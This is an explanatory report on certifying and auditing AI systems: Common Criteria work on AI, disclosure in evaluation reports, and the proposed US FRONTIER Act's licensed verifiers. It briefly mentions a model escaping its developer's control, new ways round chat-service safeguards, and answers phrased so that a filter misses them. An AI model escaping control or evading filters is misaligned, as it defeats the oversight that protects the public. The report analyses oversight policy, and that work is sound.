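| Someone publishes a new way round the safeguards | No new version, but test whether the claim still holds |

The last case is easy to overlook because nothing in the service has changed. AISI counts such outside developments as reasons to retest a model.

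Existing schemes rely on the vendor's impact analysis to decide whether a change is minor. Nobody can reliably judge the effect of new weights by reading them, and a small edit to a system prompt may affect answers on unrelated subjects. New test results would have to replace most of this written analysis for the chat service.

Patel considers two ways to avoid certifying every version. A scheme could certify the provider's development process and test occasional versions, or certify a small, stable core while the rest changes. The filter that checks the chat service's answers is an obvious candidate for the core. But the filter may also be a learned model, and a new version of the main model could phrase a dangerous answer in a way the filter does not recognise. Patel concludes that neither approach is ready for use.

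Customers also cannot check which version they are using, because the provider runs the only copy. Patel's idea of a status command for network devices would help. The service could attach a version number to each answer, and the certification body could inspect the provider's records to check whether the numbers were correct.

### Drafts for Common Criteria

The international committee responsible for the Common Criteria standard is working on several of these problems. Its *Liaison Statement* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, March 2026) describes a study of products that may not fit the current idea of a target of evaluation, including cloud services and AI. The study could lead to a new definition, so the committee has not yet settled what the first line of the chat service's Security Target should say.

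The committee's general study of AI, which began in April 2024, has led to two new standards projects. ISO/IEC 26160 would add security requirements specific to AI and notes on how evaluators should apply the existing ones. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as 3 February 2026. ISO lists it as under development, with a first draft from a working group. ISO/IEC 25959, the project on attacker strength that BSI's page proposes, was also at an early draft stage in March.

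Its editors are no longer considering only images. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an abstract by Seira Hidano of the Japanese company KDDI Research for the annual Common Criteria conference (ICCC), describes work on attack scenarios for language models and for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Testing the ratings on a sample product is only a possible later project, so there is no evidence yet that two laboratories would rate the same attack alike.

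France has two further efforts. ANSSI started a working group with French laboratories in 2025, and ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the result as general methods based on Common Criteria that aren't tied to a particular use or assurance level. The laboratory CLR Labs has written a modular Protection Profile for machine-learning systems. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the profile relies on conventional penetration testing of a system's AI-specific parts, whereas other work concentrates on attacking the model itself.

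The CLR Labs approach would suit the chat service's filters and stored weights, because laboratories already know how to test whether an intruder can reach or alter them. It would probably show less about whether the service refuses a cleverly worded request. A provider could then truthfully advertise a certified AI system even though the laboratory had hardly tested its refusals.

### What evaluation reports disclose

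Outside testers and developers already publish reports on AI models without any certification scheme. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of what such reports should contain, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each covered the list, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive):

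| What the report should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested, and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators are | 0.75 |
| What access, time and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports disclosed anything about how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by outside testers (AISI, METR and Apollo Research) disclosed nothing about this. Readers could not tell from those reports whether the testers had conflicts of interest, though the omission does not suggest that they did.

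The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report could earn full marks by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. They also depend on the researchers' judgement, and reporting may have improved since early 2025. Still, the low score for access matters for claims like the chat service's, because "no dangerous answers found" means little if the reader doesn't know whether the evaluators had two days or two months, or whether the filters were on.

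Staufer and colleagues also want reports to state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. Common Criteria documents already name the version, configuration and laboratory, so a certification report for the chat service would need only a few additions. Where a detail is confidential, the researchers suggest blacking it out, so readers at least know something is missing.

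### AI tools in evaluators' work

AI may also change how laboratories evaluate ordinary products. Ahola (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini assess evidence from two certified components for connected devices against a draft industrial security standard. The model judged each item on a checklist, and a fixed rule turned its judgements into a verdict. The system then suggested evidence for any unmet requirement. When Ahola repeated the process, 99 percent of the checklist judgements matched across runs.

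The system tended to be stricter than human auditors, but this does not show that it would help with lenient laboratories, because the two components had already been certified. The auditors had presumably accepted most of the evidence, so the system had little room to be more lenient than they were. Ahola also found that it often required more evidence than necessary. A fairer test would include products with known faults and count how many the system detected.

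Tools like this could be useful when the evidence is in documents that nobody has time to read closely, such as the security policies that revealed the fixed X9.31 keys. Laboratories are already experimenting with them. In ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (2026), Marc Le Guin of the German laboratory TÜVIT promised examples of successes and failures, and stressed that evaluators must be able to reproduce their results. The organisers of the ICCC panel *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* listed three risks, which were data protection, unreliable analysis and evaluators losing their skills. Data protection is a practical obstacle because vendors give laboratories source code and designs in confidence. One speaker in the ICCC (2026) programme planned to discuss language models that run on a laboratory's own computers, which would avoid sending this material to another company.

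Officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency warn in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that attackers also use AI to look for vulnerabilities by comparing a program before and after a patch, which can take only minutes. This makes it more dangerous to keep running a certified version while the corrected one awaits approval. The officials add that vendors now use AI to build products too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation.

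AI could also make old ratings of attacker strength wrong. Time and expertise are two of the five factors, and an attacker with a capable AI tool needs less of both. A basic attacker may now be able to exploit a flaw that once required a moderately strong one. Certification bodies could start by re-rating the unfixed flaws in the laboratories' confidential reports on network devices.

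## Proposals for AI developers to hire licensed verifiers

In July 2026 six members of the US House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced a bill that would make the largest AI developers hire licensed verifiers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill calls these verifiers **independent verification organizations (IVOs)**. Like an evaluation laboratory, an IVO would be a private body licensed by the government and hired by the company it examines. Connecticut has enacted an IVO pilot scheme, and a related bill in California failed.

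### The FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, only "very large" developers would need an IVO. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, over the previous three years, have together with their affiliates taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Probably only a handful of companies qualify. Developers with lower revenue and spending would need only a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework.

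A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

The bill requires the developer to "retain" a licensed IVO, so the developer chooses which one. The bill does not specify who pays, but it offers no public money, so the developer would have to. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result for the yearly audit. It does not forbid them for IVOs, although the Under Secretary must write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding.

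The IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally.

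At least every six months, the process would run as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any weaknesses and recommended corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

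The developer must respond to the recommendations, but the bill itself does not require it to follow them. The developer may also release a model despite a bad report. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding, for example, that its plan was misleading, its methods are obsolete or it has lost its independence. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified falls short of the acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

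The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The new text may change the July provisions described here. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver rules for AI.

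### What a certificate is worth in court

The three proposals differ most in what a good result would do for a developer that someone sues. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that criticises all of them, describes the two state versions:

| Proposal | Status | Who approves the private body | Value to the developer in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House, under revision | Under Secretary of Commerce | No protection |
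| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state's consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five IVOs | Certification helps, but is not a complete shield |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | The state attorney general | A shield from tort liability, meaning claims for compensation by people who were harmed |

SB 813 would have made certification voluntary, with a legal shield as the reward. A voluntary scheme needs some reward, and Common Criteria had few customers until governments made certificates a condition of sale. But a legal shield is a risky reward, because a certificate from a lenient verifier would protect the developer as well as one from a strict verifier, and if the certificate was wrong, the injured person would bear the loss.

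The banking industry's expert witnesses relied in court on a payment terminal being "certified", even though certification gave no legal protection, but the customer's side could still challenge that evidence. Connecticut's version presumably allows such a challenge too, which makes it safer than SB 813.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a report might even help someone suing the developer, because the public copy could list weaknesses that the developer never corrected. The bill protects the IVOs instead. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since one incident could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes most of the financial risk that might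 make an IVO careful, leaving the loss of its licence as the main threat.

### The bill beside Common Criteria

| | Common Criteria | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of laboratory | The vendor chooses a licensed laboratory | The developer chooses a licensed IVO |
| Government review | A certification body reviews every evaluation before issuing a certificate | The government receives every report but does not have to approve it |
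| Publication | The Security Target and a short certification report | A summary and a redacted copy of the full report |
| Revocation | Authorities can withdraw a laboratory's licence, but critics knew of no case by 2012 | The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on certain findings |
| Updates after release | The certificate covers one version, and the vendor reports changes | The IVO keeps assessing the developer and must report when an earlier finding no longer holds |

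Developers' choice of IVO may weaken the bill more than vendors' choice of laboratory weakens Common Criteria, because IVOs would have so few possible clients. Suppose an IVO has five equally profitable clients and would permanently lose one by writing a harsh report. That would cost it a fifth of its future profit, whereas a lenient report would cost it all of that profit, but only if the government revoked its licence. Leniency is therefore more profitable as long as the chance of revocation is below 20 percent. For a laboratory with 100 equally profitable clients, the threshold is 1 percent.

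The bill does not limit how often a developer may change IVOs. But a developer would gain less by leaving a strict IVO than a product vendor would by leaving a strict laboratory, because the IVO's harsh report would already have reached the government and, in redacted form, the public. A vendor whose product is failing an evaluation can withdraw before there is a certification report to publish.

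The bill's largest weakness is that it does not require government review. APACS approved the Ingenico terminal after a licensed laboratory wrote a report that no certification body read. Under the bill, officials would have the IVO's report but would not have to check it. Skipping review would spare developers a queue like the one that delayed OpenSSL's certificate for 13 months. But there are so few developers that a small expert staff could probably read every report in full.

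The bill partly makes up for this by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments, including ones to reproduce an IVO's findings. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do that work, which would be a better check than the routine ones under the European scheme, where the original laboratory helps to re-examine its own work. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so a busy or unwilling official might never order one.

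The bill's publication rules are clearly stronger than those of Common Criteria, under which outsiders never see a laboratory's full technical report, even in redacted form. A developer that redacts part of an IVO's report must describe what it removed and why, and officials can challenge a redaction as too broad. But the permitted reasons for redaction cover a lot, including protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are much of what a reader would want to know about. The bill also does not require developers to publish the IVO's opinion on their planned corrections, or the extra reports the IVO writes when an earlier finding stops being true.

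The revocation rules are stronger as written, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence once the findings were made, whereas most licensing authorities can choose a milder penalty. But somebody must first make those findings, and an official might hesitate to do so if revocation would leave several developers without a verifier. The exception for weaknesses that the IVO reported is useful because it encourages an IVO to put problems in writing to protect its licence. However, it could also lead an IVO to list every conceivable problem, so that readers could not tell which ones mattered.

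The bill handles updates to AI models better than a product certificate does. An IVO assesses how the company manages its models, so a new version does not make its work obsolete. It must send an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained a new ability. Under Common Criteria, the vendor usually describes its own changes and first judges how much they matter. An IVO still has to notice a change, however. The bill gives it access to records, staff and systems, but sets no schedule for testing each new release.

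The standard that IVOs apply is much looser than a Protection Profile. Catastrophic risk is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so two honest IVOs could reach different conclusions from the same evidence because one expected greater benefits. Each IVO also proposes its own methods, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set. Common Criteria gives laboratories much less freedom, and the United States moved to prescribed tests partly because more open-ended evaluations had been disappointing. A fixed list of tests might be worse for AI models, because testing their behaviour is still an immature science, but payment by the client does more harm when the examiner has more discretion.

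### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea behind these proposals under the name "regulatory markets". In her model, the government sets the outcome it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires companies to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues for a version called "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

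The argument, as AI Frontiers summarises it, is that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve. *Fathom Applauds Introduction of the FRONTIER Act* adds that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

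The certification record supports part of this, since both American schemes have run short of government reviewers, while private laboratories could expand. The record also supports the complaint about fixed rules, because vendors kept using the X9.31 random number generator for years after NIST had published better ones.

But the government would still need expertise to license verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to judge whether an applicant's methods can keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which is harder than checking whether a laboratory can follow a published test. If the government cannot attract people who understand advanced AI, it will also struggle to tell a good IVO from a bad one.

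The argument from competition is the least convincing, because competition would reward quality only if somebody regularly measured it. Laboratories that compete for vendors gain little from being strict, as the payment terminal case suggested. Fathom answers that IVOs would be accountable for real outcomes, but catastrophes are rare. A careless IVO could work for decades without one, and its clients would have little reason to leave it in the meantime.

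The bill requires GAO to report yearly on the IVO market, including the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. It does not require GAO to report how often IVOs miss serious problems. In 2006, GAO criticised the Common Criteria scheme for not measuring whether it worked, and the bill could repeat that omission.

### Insurance instead of referees

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives those organisations a reason to be lenient. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but similarly argues that it lacks both truly independent verification and records made at the time of events.

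The essay's remedy is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so even if developers looked for a lenient insurer, insurers would have a reason to inspect them carefully and charge the dangerous ones more.

Underwriters' Laboratories is the best precedent, because it tested products for insurers, who bore the cost of fires. But an insurer has reason to demand safety only to the extent that the law makes its client liable. British banks often blamed cardholders for fraud involving payment terminals, so a company that insured the terminal's maker might have paid little and had little reason to demand a better design. Insuring AI developers would therefore fit badly with a liability shield such as SB 813's.

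Insurers would also have few claims to learn from. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent likely if the yearly chance of one were 1 percent, and still about 60 percent likely if it were 5 percent, although the second risk justifies five times the premium. An insurer would therefore have to rely on technical assessments, much as the government would. Losses from a large enough catastrophe could also exceed the insurer's capital, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about losses beyond that point.

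An insurer would not have learned of the ROCA flaw from claims, for example, because there were no known attacks by criminals. The insurer would have needed experts to examine the library, and they could have missed the flaw as the laboratories did.

### Assignment and payment by a public body

A public body could choose the IVO for each developer, or collect a fee from developers and pay the IVO itself. The bill already provides for fees to cover the cost of registering developers, so adding a fee to pay IVOs would be a small change. Having the public body choose the IVO would do more than public payment alone, because a developer that picks its own IVO could avoid strict ones.

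The Orange Book scheme, in which NSA evaluated products itself, is the closest precedent for verification run entirely by the government. NSA's evaluators could be strict, but they were slow. Slowness would matter less for AI, since a handful of developers with two reports a year each would produce a small, predictable amount of work.

Having a public body assign IVOs to developers would address a problem that did not cause most of the failures in the earlier cases, since even a stricter laboratory would probably have passed those products. Assignment would help most in cases like the Ingenico terminal, where a stricter examiner could have found the flaw. AI assessments depend heavily on judgement, so more of their failures may be of this kind. The public body would have to match IVOs to developers by expertise. A government that wanted its own AI industry to succeed might also assign lenient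 IVOs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) focuses on what auditors can see and how thoroughly they work. It calls for outside auditors to have deep, secure access to confidential information and to check a developer's claims and practices against relevant standards. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer.

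The X9.31 case supports the demand for access, since testing the output could not reveal a fixed key. As with EALs, customers could misread a high level as proof of safety, when the levels grade how thorough the audit is.

### Outside testing today

AI developers already let outsiders test some models, mostly under private agreements. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its AI institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI and the private organisations METR and Apollo Research also test models, but in the reports that Staufer and colleagues sampled, they did not disclose how they were chosen or paid.

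Where testing is voluntary, a developer can decide how much access to give and when to end it. The FRONTIER Act would limit this control more than it would limit the developer's choice of tester. A very large developer that refused its IVO necessary access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That is modest for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years, but a court could also order the developer to comply.

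Outside assessment has wide support in principle. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Support for the FRONTIER Act is more qualified. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. States could no longer impose new requirements for developers to undergo audits for catastrophic risk, so if the federal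 system were weak, there would be no stricter state system alongside it.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI published its own plan in June. It proposed that Congress turn recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the same matters. The company also wants a stronger CAISI. The plan came out seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, so it is not an endorsement of the bill, but it shows that at least one likely "very large" developer wants a single federal system with a larger role for a government testing centre.
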